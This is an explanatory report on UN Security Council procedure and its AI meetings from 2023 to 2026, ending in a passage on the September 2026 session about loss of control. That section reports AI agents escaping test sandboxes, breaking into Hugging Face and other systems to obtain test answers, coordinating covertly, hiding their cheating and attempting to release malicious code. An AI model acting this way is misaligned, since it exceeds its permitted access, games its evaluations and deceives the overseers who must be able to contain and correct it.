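# The UN Security Council and catastrophic AI risk: the meetings so far, what may follow and what precedent they set

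## How the Security Council takes up a subject and what a meeting can produce

The United Nations Security Council is the 15-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. On 23 September 2026 it held a high-level meeting on the dangers of increasingly capable artificial intelligence, and executives from three leading AI companies briefed it, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). It is still unclear whether the Council will meet on catastrophic AI risk again, whether such a meeting can end in a decision, and what effect any of this has outside the Council. The answers depend largely on procedure, because the Council's rules make a meeting fairly easy to get and a binding text very hard to adopt.

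Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk, the most severe kind of catastrophic risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Speakers at the September meeting described the risks slightly differently. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, named misuse, for instance to develop biological weapons, and loss of control if AI capabilities accelerate beyond what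 developers can handle. Concentration of power fits the definition less neatly because it could do great harm while the systems work exactly as their owners intend.

### Members, votes and the veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and five of them leave each January. In January 2027, Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe will replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia (United Nations, *General Assembly Holds Election of Non-permanent Members of Security Council*). Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay until the end of 2027 (UN Geneva, 2026). Elected members cannot stand for a consecutive term, so they have two years to promote a subject. South Korea,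 which brought AI to the Council in September 2025, had left by the time of the 2026 meeting.

Article 24 of the United Nations Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". It doesn't list permitted subjects, so the Council can discuss a technology. Under Article 27, each member has one vote, and procedural decisions need nine votes in favour from any members. Decisions on all other matters, known as substantive, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five permanent members can therefore veto a substantive draft by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

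*The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by the research group Security Council Report, counts 141 vetoes by the Soviet Union and its successor Russia up to the end of March 2019, 85 by the United States, 32 by the United Kingdom, 18 by France and 14 by China. The United Kingdom and France had cast none since 1989. These counts leave out the "hidden" veto, where a sponsor never formally submits a draft because a permanent member has threatened to block it or clearly would. The veto can therefore determine what states draft on a subject even when no vetoes on it have been recorded.

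### How a subject reaches the agenda

The Council presidency passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order. With 15 members, a country's turn comes about every 15 months, so an elected member holds the presidency once in its term, or twice if the timing allows. The president has modest formal powers to call meetings, approve the provisional agenda and preside. Its main opportunity is the monthly programme of work, to which it usually adds events on subjects it cares about. UN staff fill in the items that earlier decisions require, such as regular reports and the renewal of peacekeeping mandates. Members' diplomats settle the programme about two weeks before the month begins, and their ambassadors go through it over breakfast on the first working day.

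Diplomats call such an addition a signature event. Malta held two in April 2024, when the Council held 30 formal meetings, according to the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024). Malta's foreign minister chaired one of them, a debate on young people and security in the Mediterranean. South Korea planned its AI briefing as the signature event of its presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published before the meeting. France did much the same a year later. As president for September 2026, it initiated that month's AI meeting, scheduled it for the week when world leaders gather at the General Assembly, and had its foreign minister preside, according to the Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

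A government that does not hold the presidency can still seek a meeting. Under Rule 2 of the *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946), the president "shall call" a meeting when any Council member asks for one. In practice, the president consults the other members first and, as Security Council Report notes, may choose not to call a meeting if they disagree about holding it. Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member, whether or not it sits on the Council, bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council. The General Assembly can also draw the Council's attention to one. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General raise any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security, which would be the obvious route in a sudden AI emergency.

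Each formal meeting also needs an agenda item. Most thematic meetings, which address a general subject rather than one country or conflict, take place under "Maintenance of international peace and security", as Malta's Mediterranean debate did. This existing item repeats the wording of Article 24 and covers almost any subject, so nobody has to negotiate a new title. A separate item is a bigger step because it joins the list of matters of which the Council is formally "seized". Under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), its current guide to working methods, an item normally stays on that list until three calendar years pass without a formal meeting on it, and even then any UN member can ask to keep it for another year. Using the general item lets members discuss AI once without agreeing that it is a standing part of the Council's business.

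The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* says that a separate AI agenda item would need a degree of consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. This is plausible as a description of the politics, but it overstates what the rules require. The Council treats adding an agenda item as a procedural matter, so nine votes are enough.

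### Why one permanent member cannot stop a meeting

The Council begins every formal meeting by adopting the agenda, normally without a vote. A member that wants to stop the meeting objects at this point, and the president then puts the agenda to a procedural vote, in which permanent members have no veto. In the UN's early years, members sometimes argued over whether a question was procedural, and the Council had to vote on that first. According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024), practice has since established that convening a meeting and including an agenda item are both procedural.

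The Security Council can hold a meeting even when two permanent members vote against it. In December 2014 ten members asked for a meeting on human rights in North Korea, and China objected. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, an online supplement to Sievers and Daws's book on Council procedure, records that eleven members voted to go ahead, two voted against and two abstained, so the Council met. On 31 January 2022 the United States sought a public meeting on the Russian troops massing at Ukraine's border. Russia called it "megaphone diplomacy" and demanded a vote. Ten members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Gabon, India and Kenya abstained, so the meeting went ahead. Russia still invaded less than four weeks later, which suggests how little a meeting can achieve alone.

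When a proposed meeting is put to a vote, it still needs nine votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In March 2018 a proposed briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief failed with eight votes in favour, four against and three abstentions. In March 2024 Russia sought a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. No member voted against it, but 12 abstained and the proposal failed. Russia tried again three days later under the broad agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security" and got only six votes, so using that item does not secure a meeting that too few members want. To block a meeting on AI, a permanent member would have to persuade six other members to abstain or vote against it.

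Such attempts are rare. Sievers and Daws describe 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, 19 of them on adopting an agenda, and none concerned AI. They found the result essentially predictable in all but one case. Members who force a vote they expect to lose seem to do it to put their opposition on record. A disagreement over the month's programme does not necessarily prevent a meeting either. In September 2018, members could not agree on whether to include Nicaragua and adopted no programme on the first working day, but the Council met on Nicaragua the next day.

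### Formats, from the lightest to the weightiest

Of the Security Council's meeting formats, the Arria-formula meeting commits it to the least. One or more members invite the others, who may stay away, and there is no official written record. The format is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 invited colleagues to hear a Bosnian priest over coffee because no existing format let the priest brief them in private. Albania and the United Arab Emirates used it for a meeting on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea for one on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025. Speakers who lose a procedural vote can also brief members this way, as the UN's human rights chief did on the same day that the vote on the Syria briefing failed.

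An informal interactive dialogue is also off the record, but the Council president chairs it and all 15 members attend. The format dates from February 2009, when the African Union and the Arab League wanted to discuss the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president and some members opposed a formal meeting. On 2 September 2026, three weeks before the high-level meeting, the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

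Formal public meetings carry more weight because they require an agreed agenda and leave a verbatim record, so other governments can later hold speakers to what they said. The most common type is the briefing, in which officials or outside experts speak first and Council members respond; 22 of the 29 public meetings during Malta's month as Council president were briefings. The Council's first two formal meetings on AI, in July 2023 and December 2024, were also briefings. In a debate, states with a direct stake in the matter also take part. In an open debate, any UN member may ask to speak, so the meeting shows where many more governments stand. At an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change on 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief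 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The Council's president can hold a briefing or an open debate as a summit or high-level meeting, in which ministers, heads of government or heads of state take the seats that ambassadors normally fill. Their presence brings publicity and makes it harder for a government to disown what it said, but it adds no legal force and does not change the voting rules.

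### What can come out of a meeting

Most of what the Council produces takes one of the forms below.

| Outcome | Agreement needed | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | Only the speeches, and a record if the meeting was formal |
| Press statement | All 15 members | Not a Council decision |
| Presidential statement | All 15 members | A formal decision, but not generally treated as binding |
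| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | A formal decision; its wording determines whether it binds |
| Chapter VII resolution | Nine votes and no veto, with a finding under Article 39 | Can impose duties on all UN members, sanctions or the use of force |

A resolution carries more weight than a press statement or a presidential statement, but it can be easier to adopt. Any member, including an elected one, can hold up either kind of statement, while only a permanent member can stop a resolution alone. Resolution 2774 on Ukraine passed in February 2025 with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, a level of disagreement that would normally have prevented a presidential statement. If most members wanted a text on AI and one elected member objected, a resolution might therefore be easier to adopt than a statement. A permanent member that objected could block both.

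Consensus texts can take a long time even on familiar subjects. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years in September 2026, after reportedly tense talks over which groups to name and what to write about new technology. The closest precedent on AI is a statement that Switzerland drafted and the Council adopted in October 2024. It committed members to consider scientific advances more systematically, especially their effects on peace and security, and placed no duty on anyone else.

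A Council member known as the "penholder" drafts a resolution. This is usually France, the United Kingdom or the United States, although any member may do it. Members negotiate the text and then have a period, normally 24 hours, for last comments. The sponsor then has the text printed "in blue", which signals that it is ready for a vote. The Council's working-methods note expressly allows it to adopt the outcome of an open debate on a later day, so a meeting that ends without a text may still lead to one.

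Article 25 binds UN members to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". But many resolutions only urge or recommend, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that one must read a resolution's language carefully before concluding that it binds anyone. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations and "other means of communication", and Article 42 covers military action. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains that before adopting enforcement measures, the Council must determine under Article 39 "the existence of any threat to the peace", or find that a state has already broken the peace or committed aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied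 the phrase to much more than war between states. The Council would decide in the first instance whether AI qualifies, which would take nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members.

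## The Council's first AI meetings, 2023 to 2025

Before September 2026 the Council had held three formal meetings on AI, on 18 July 2023, 19 December 2024 and 24 September 2025. All three took place under the Council's general agenda item, and none produced a text. At least one speaker at each meeting raised loss of control of AI or a threat to human existence, but most speeches were about weapons, disinformation and poorer countries' access to the technology.

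### July 2023: extinction comes up at the first meeting

The United Kingdom called the first meeting during its presidency, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Conveners usually circulate a concept note, a short paper that explains why they want the discussion and suggests questions. In its note, attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), the United Kingdom proposed to discuss AI's possible implications for peace and security and to promote its safe and responsible use. One sentence covered experts' warnings that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. Most of the rest was about uses of AI in peacekeeping and mediation, and risks such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

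The British suggested three questions: how Council members could promote safe AI while keeping its benefits for development, how AI could improve the UN's peace and security work and what precautions that would require, and how the Council could better monitor the risk that AI makes conflicts worse. None was about losing control of AI. They proposed a modest role for the Council, which could hear experts, affirm international cooperation and take account of AI in relevant mandates and resolutions.

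The briefers were more alarmed. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", according to the official record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He welcomed calls for a new UN body, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor and govern the technology. He said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful models are already available to the public, they cross borders almost without trace, and private companies lead their development.

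Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed the danger to misuse and unpredictability, and did not mention extinction. He said a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. He also said developers do not understand their own systems well, and compared them to people building engines without the science of combustion. He proposed testing, arguing that governments that cannot measure what a system can do have to rely on the companies for information and cannot hold them to account.

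Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the most direct statement of the day. He said that existing AI systems process information without any understanding, but that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, people had no protection against an AI that exploited human weaknesses, and such a system would not know what death meant. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect humanity, and finding one might take decades. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security, but no member endorsed the idea in the discussion that followed.

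Among the 15 members, Mozambique, China and Ecuador came closest to sharing this worry. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister warned that the technology might soon advance too fast to control safely, and he wanted states to negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must stop AI from running away "like a wild horse" and must keep the ability to pause it at critical moments. The phrase became better known as "runaway horse", from a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post ran as *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. Ecuador's ambassador raised alignment, the problem of making AI serve people and not destroy them. Japan asked in passing whether humanity had the self-discipline to control AI, and Albania attributed warnings about civilisation to people who were "more alarmist".

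Members spent far more of the meeting on other subjects. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned disinformation or false information, and at least 12 mentioned autonomous weapons or other military uses.

Russia was not the only member to object to the venue. Some governments that welcomed the briefing also doubted whether the Council should lead on AI. Brazil thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology primarily as a security matter, and preferred the General Assembly for any structured, long-term discussion. Ghana said the Council should not develop principles for AI on its own, because every UN member had an equal stake.

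### Informal meetings and a promise about science

Between the formal meetings, Council members also discussed AI in informal Arria-formula meetings. China had already held one on emerging technologies in 2021, which Zhang later described as the first time anyone had brought AI to the Council's attention. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held their meeting on disinformation in December 2023, and Switzerland held one in May 2024 to show what AI could do for peace operations.

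The informal meeting that Greece, France and South Korea organised in April 2025 may have been the most consequential. South Korea convened the formal debate that September, and France convened the one a year later. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said at the September 2025 debate that it built on the April meeting. It is hard to know how much the April meeting contributed, because South Korea had worked on military AI since at least 2023 and might well have chosen the subject anyway.

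The presidential statement of October 2024 is the Council's only agreed text from these years that bears closely on AI. It followed a briefing on scientific developments that Switzerland organised, as the Swiss representative recalled in the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). In the statement, the Council promised to consider scientific advances more systematically, which concerns what it pays attention to. Members could keep that promise by arranging a briefing, and they would still have to agree on which advances matter.

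Russia accepted the statement like every other member, but two months later it told the Council that this was the wrong place to deal with AI. The statement therefore doesn't establish that members agree AI belongs on the Council's agenda. Governments that want another meeting can cite it, but others can object to the meeting while still accepting the whole statement.

### December 2024: the United States asks for enforceable norms

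The United States made a meeting on AI one of the signature events of its Council presidency in December 2024, according to Security Council Report. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it a month before the Biden administration left office. By then the General Assembly had done considerably more on AI than the Council. It had adopted two resolutions by consensus, one from the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one from China on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In September 2024 governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a forum for all UN members.

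Blinken wanted the Council to take part in this work. He argued that it had adapted to earlier threats such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that its members now had to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He did not explain how enforcement would work. He warned of destructive cyberattacks, surveillance of journalists and dissidents, manipulation of public opinion, and weapons that malfunction and start a conflict. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, gave a hostile reading of the American concept note, interpreting it as a call for an international system of AI governance that would leave some industries and states outside it.

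The two outside briefers were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Li asked governments to invest in public AI research and proposed a multilateral research institute that would also set norms for responsible development. LeCun told members there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He said current systems did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan.

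That argument could reassure people only while the limits lasted, and LeCun himself expected dramatic progress within a decade. He thought AI would eventually surpass human intellectual abilities. He argued that such systems would still obey people and stay under human control, because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as unbreakable laws would shape a person's. He did not tell the Council how engineers would build guardrails that work reliably. He also asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta was a leading producer of these models.

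South Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, took the opposite view. He said future threats could come not only from people who abuse AI "but also from AI being out of human control", and he called the threat potentially boundless. Two governments that had raised this kind of danger in 2023 now focused on other issues. Mozambique asked for binding standards on AI in armed conflict and did not repeat its idea of a treaty on existential risk. Ecuador spoke of concentrated power, terrorism and autonomous weapons.

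Guterres also changed his emphasis. He said that the fate of humankind must never depend on "the black box of an algorithm", but he was referring to decisions to use force, above all nuclear force. He spent much of the rest of his speech on cyberattacks, deepfakes and the competition that data centres create for energy, water and minerals. A diplomat who heard only the December meeting would probably have concluded that the main problem was how armies and propagandists use AI.

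### September 2025: a briefer describes irreversible loss of control

South Korea's debate had a higher profile than either earlier meeting. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it during the General Assembly's high-level week. It was also an open debate, and eleven states outside the Council spoke on the first day before Lee suspended the meeting until the following afternoon.

The organisers wanted members to discuss how to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits, and what part the Council should play. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their concept note posed these questions:

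- How can states use AI, and guide its development, to advance peace and security?
- How can the Council help to ensure responsible uses of AI that comply with international law and support peace operations, conflict prevention and early warning?
- What are the most immediate risks from the misuse of AI, and how can the Council address them with its existing tools?
- How can the Council strengthen other international efforts to secure responsible AI?

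The third question concerned people misusing AI, but Yoshua Bengio, who briefed by video, also discussed the risk of people losing control of it. He told members that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten, and that companies' use of AI in their own research could speed this up. He said scientists did not know how to design systems that reliably follow instructions and do no harm. If capabilities kept growing without scientific guarantees of safety, he said, AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk". He asked governments to plan for this even if its probability was small. The wording comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

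Bengio and LeCun agreed that AI would probably overtake people, but they differed over whether anyone knows how to keep such a system under control. Bengio's claim on this point was more specific. He could also cite the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts that he chaired, although it sets out scientists' disagreements as well as their consensus. He wanted more research on safe design and better technology for verifying agreements, because rival countries will not take each other's word. The third briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, talked instead about the need for smaller and cheaper systems, so that more than a handful of companies and countries could build advanced AI.

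Lee also raised the fear that Bengio had described. He borrowed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub and added that it might grow into a predator "that devours us". But he listed disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks as the consequences of AI escaping human control. Slovenia's president agreed that AI was both an existential threat and a great opportunity. Russia's representative said that a race to develop AI without matching safety efforts could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, dismissed the idea, listing "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

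Most of the other Council members had more immediate concerns. Eleven of the 15 mentioned disinformation or fake content. Pakistan's defence minister said that in his country's recent fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He argued that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves less time for diplomacy. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. A meeting confined to loss of control would have left out much of what worries these governments about AI.

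Some speakers suggested things for the Council to do. Slovenia asked for regular briefings on AI from the Secretary-General, and Somalia for regular assessments of emerging threats. Morocco, which was not a member, thought the Council could keep AI capabilities away from terrorists with an approach like that of Resolution 1540, the Council's 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. Two of the Council's next members also spoke. Portugal's president wanted practical measures such as guides to AI in conflict and help for UN missions facing disinformation. Kyrgyzstan's president promised to work for peaceful uses of AI if other states elected his country.

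### How the permanent members' positions moved

China became more supportive of a role for the Council. In 2023 Zhang suggested only that the Council could study AI in conflict situations and add to the UN's tools for peace. By 2025 China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, was calling the Council's role in global AI governance and in managing non-traditional security risks "indispensable". The specific tasks he gave it were fairly narrow, mainly exploring AI in peacekeeping and responding to misuse by terrorists and criminals. At all three meetings China said that AI must stay under human control and criticised technological barriers and exclusive groups of countries. It would probably want any Council text on human control to reflect that criticism.

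Russia objected to the venue every time, though its reasons changed. In 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the choice of the Council was "not obvious to us". He argued that too little was known about AI and that the British note had not shown any inherent connection with peace and security. He told members that he had asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to international peace. According to the UN Security Council record, the answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He presented this, rather oddly, as support for his view that the connection was artificial.

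In 2024 Nebenzia argued that AI was a global issue and that the UN machinery governments had already designed for it did not include the Council. In 2025 Russia added that Western states were overrepresented among the 15 members and might use the Council to lock in their technological lead. It said it supported the UN's coordinating role and welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, whose terms the General Assembly had settled a month earlier. Russia's later position will be harder to change than an objection about missing evidence, because new evidence does not affect who sits on the Council. Despite these objections, Russia did not force a procedural vote on any of the three agendas.

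The United States changed its position the most. In 2023 its representative welcomed further talks on when and how the Council should act against misuse of AI, and Blinken went further in 2024. Nine months later Kratsios said the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" in the global governance of AI (words also in the UN press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). He wanted countries to cooperate through deals and diplomacy, and American companies to export complete AI systems to allies and trade partners.

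A new US administration had taken office between the two speeches, which suggests that the US position could change again under another one. Kratsios also did not ask the Council to stop discussing AI. He thanked South Korea for the debate and acknowledged that improper uses of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. Russia accepted UN coordination outside the Council, while the United States took part in the Council's discussion but rejected international control by any body.

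Britain and France consistently supported Council discussion of AI, but neither made loss of control its theme. Cleverly announced the first global summit on AI safety at the 2023 meeting, but his examples were deterrence, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 Britain focused on peacekeeping and on research funding for African countries. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told the 2025 debate that superintelligence was "on the horizon", then described the danger mainly as new weapons, disinformation and unintended escalation.

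In 2025 France said the Council had a specific role in conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding, where it could add to the work of other bodies. At all three meetings, France raised human control only in relation to autonomous weapons and the use of force.

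## The September 2026 meeting on losing control of AI

At the Council's first three AI meetings, most speakers who raised loss of control gave it a sentence or two. On 23 September 2026, it was the main reason for meeting. Security Council Report described this as the Council's first meeting focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France could point to events from that summer, whereas Bengio had described to the Council a year earlier something that might happen.

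### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate a system from the outside world. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a French-American platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face reconstructed the events and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc.

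France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote that the agents attacked another company to get the answers to a test they had been set, and that nobody had asked them to cheat in this way. His essay appeared in the French journal Le Grand Continent as *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). The UN's Scientific Panel also described the case in a brief on AI agents, issued just as the General Assembly opened. The panel found that a swarm of agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

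OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May, before the July break-in, at RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. According to Barrot, several versions of Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to escape. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.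 It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

OpenAI's agents got past barriers built to contain them, which is close to what people mean by losing control. In Anthropic's cases, the barrier was missing because of human error, and the models then failed to stop when they should have. Better engineering might fairly easily prevent incidents like Anthropic's. Escapes like those at OpenAI are harder to prevent, since a more capable agent will presumably be better at finding ways out.

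Another case became public on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case came out too late to influence France's decision to hold a meeting. It was still the most relevant of these cases to a body of governments, because an American company's system had entered a foreign state's computers without that state knowing for months.

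Barrot wrote that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident, and he was probably right. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The known damage from these cases was small: stolen test answers, unauthorised access to several systems and some malicious code. The Hugging Face episode lasted five days, which is a long time for a company's agents to be loose in someone else's systems, but it was not a lasting loss of control. Treating it as evidence of catastrophic risk requires predicting that later systems will behave similarly and be much harder to stop.

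### France's case for using the Council

France gave two reasons for bringing the matter to the Council, and they support somewhat different things.

The first concerned dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes such expertise more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. A person who once needed years of training to make a dangerous pathogen might need much less with a capable AI system. The Council already deals with the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so by this reasoning a technology that spreads the knowledge to make them also falls within its remit.

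This argument is legally safer because it extends something the Council has long done. But it covers only people misusing AI, for example to learn how to make chemical weapons, and not an agent that leaves its sandbox to cheat on a test.

In his essay, Barrot wrote that the summer's incidents show AI models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that they are a real threat when they do. France, a permanent member that also held the presidency, considered the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. Barrot did not claim that the incidents themselves had endangered international peace, which would have been hard to argue. His argument depends on where the technology is heading, so it will persuade governments that expect agents to become much more capable, while others will see a few security failures that companies and police can handle.

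France had moved a long way from raising human control only in relation to weapons. As recently as 31 December 2025, it supported a joint statement on AI and international peace and security that Slovenia initiated as its Council term ended, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Denmark and Greece also backed the statement, which recognised AI's potential for peace and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly. Those risks come from how people use AI, whereas the 2026 meeting was about what AI systems might do without being told to.

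The plan became public on 14 September, when *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026) reported a French diplomatic source as saying that a Council meeting on AI should take place the following week. Unless other Council members knew earlier, they had little more than a week to prepare, which is enough time to write a speech but hardly enough to negotiate a text.

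Barrot wrote that he had decided to *convoquer* (a French verb that can mean "summon") the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Council's Rule 39 lets it invite people who can supply useful information, but neither the rule nor the presidency gives France the power to make executives appear, so they came voluntarily. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gave the planned order of speakers as Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, both by video link. France had invited the heads of the two companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems, and the head of a company those agents had broken into.

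### Bengio: licences, incident reports and a race that companies could leave

Bengio opened with the incidents. According to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told members that the agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He said they had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He named no company, but his description fits the Hugging Face case well. It fits Anthropic's four cases less well, because the company found no concealment in them.

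He then turned to misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. His main proposal was that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. To enforce this, he wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. Developers would also have to monitor their systems, report all security incidents and carry liability insurance.

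The requirement to prove safety before training is the most demanding part, and the summer's events give it some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a licence required only for public release would not have covered them. But nobody can examine a finished system before it is trained, so the experts would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models.

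Insurance would probably do less. It works when an insurer can estimate the likely losses and pay for them, as with a data breach. No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, so a company's premium would reflect only the smaller harms and not the ones that worried Bengio most.

Bengio also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Without these, governments cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent or just more visible. One company might publish a sandbox escape as a security breach while another records a similar one internally as a failed test. He presented this request as part of a broader aim to make science independent of the companies. He also wanted international agreements to guarantee technical methods that make AI safe by design.

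In his speech, Bengio rejected AI companies' common argument that they would like to slow down but cannot, because a competitor would overtake them. He said that the race is "not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can", he said, but added that nobody should count on them to do so.

Bengio is right that any single company can slow down. The companies also have a point, because a company that slows down alone does not end the race and may only lose its place in it. Bengio's proposals address this second problem better than his rhetoric does. If every developer had to meet the same licence conditions, a company would lose much less by being cautious. But this works only if the conditions apply in both the United States and China. Bengio seemed to have this in mind when he spoke of a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago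 who want the same things for their children.

He addressed his proposals to governments in general and did not ask the Council for a particular decision. He also did not say which body would issue the licences, receive the incident reports or write the agreements.

### Altman: no system without strong evidence of safety

Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). According to Xinhua, he said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe.

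Taken literally, that is a strict standard, and it is not clear that OpenAI had met it in July. Altman and Bengio used fairly similar words about evidence, but Bengio specified that independent experts should judge it. In Xinhua's account of Altman's speech, the company provides the evidence, but Altman does not specify who decides whether it is strong enough. Such a promise has little effect unless someone outside the company can reject the evidence.

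His practical requests were more detailed. He asked for common international standards for measuring what frontier AI systems can do and assessing their risks, and for fast, accurate ways to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Governments could do much of this without a treaty and without slowing any company down.

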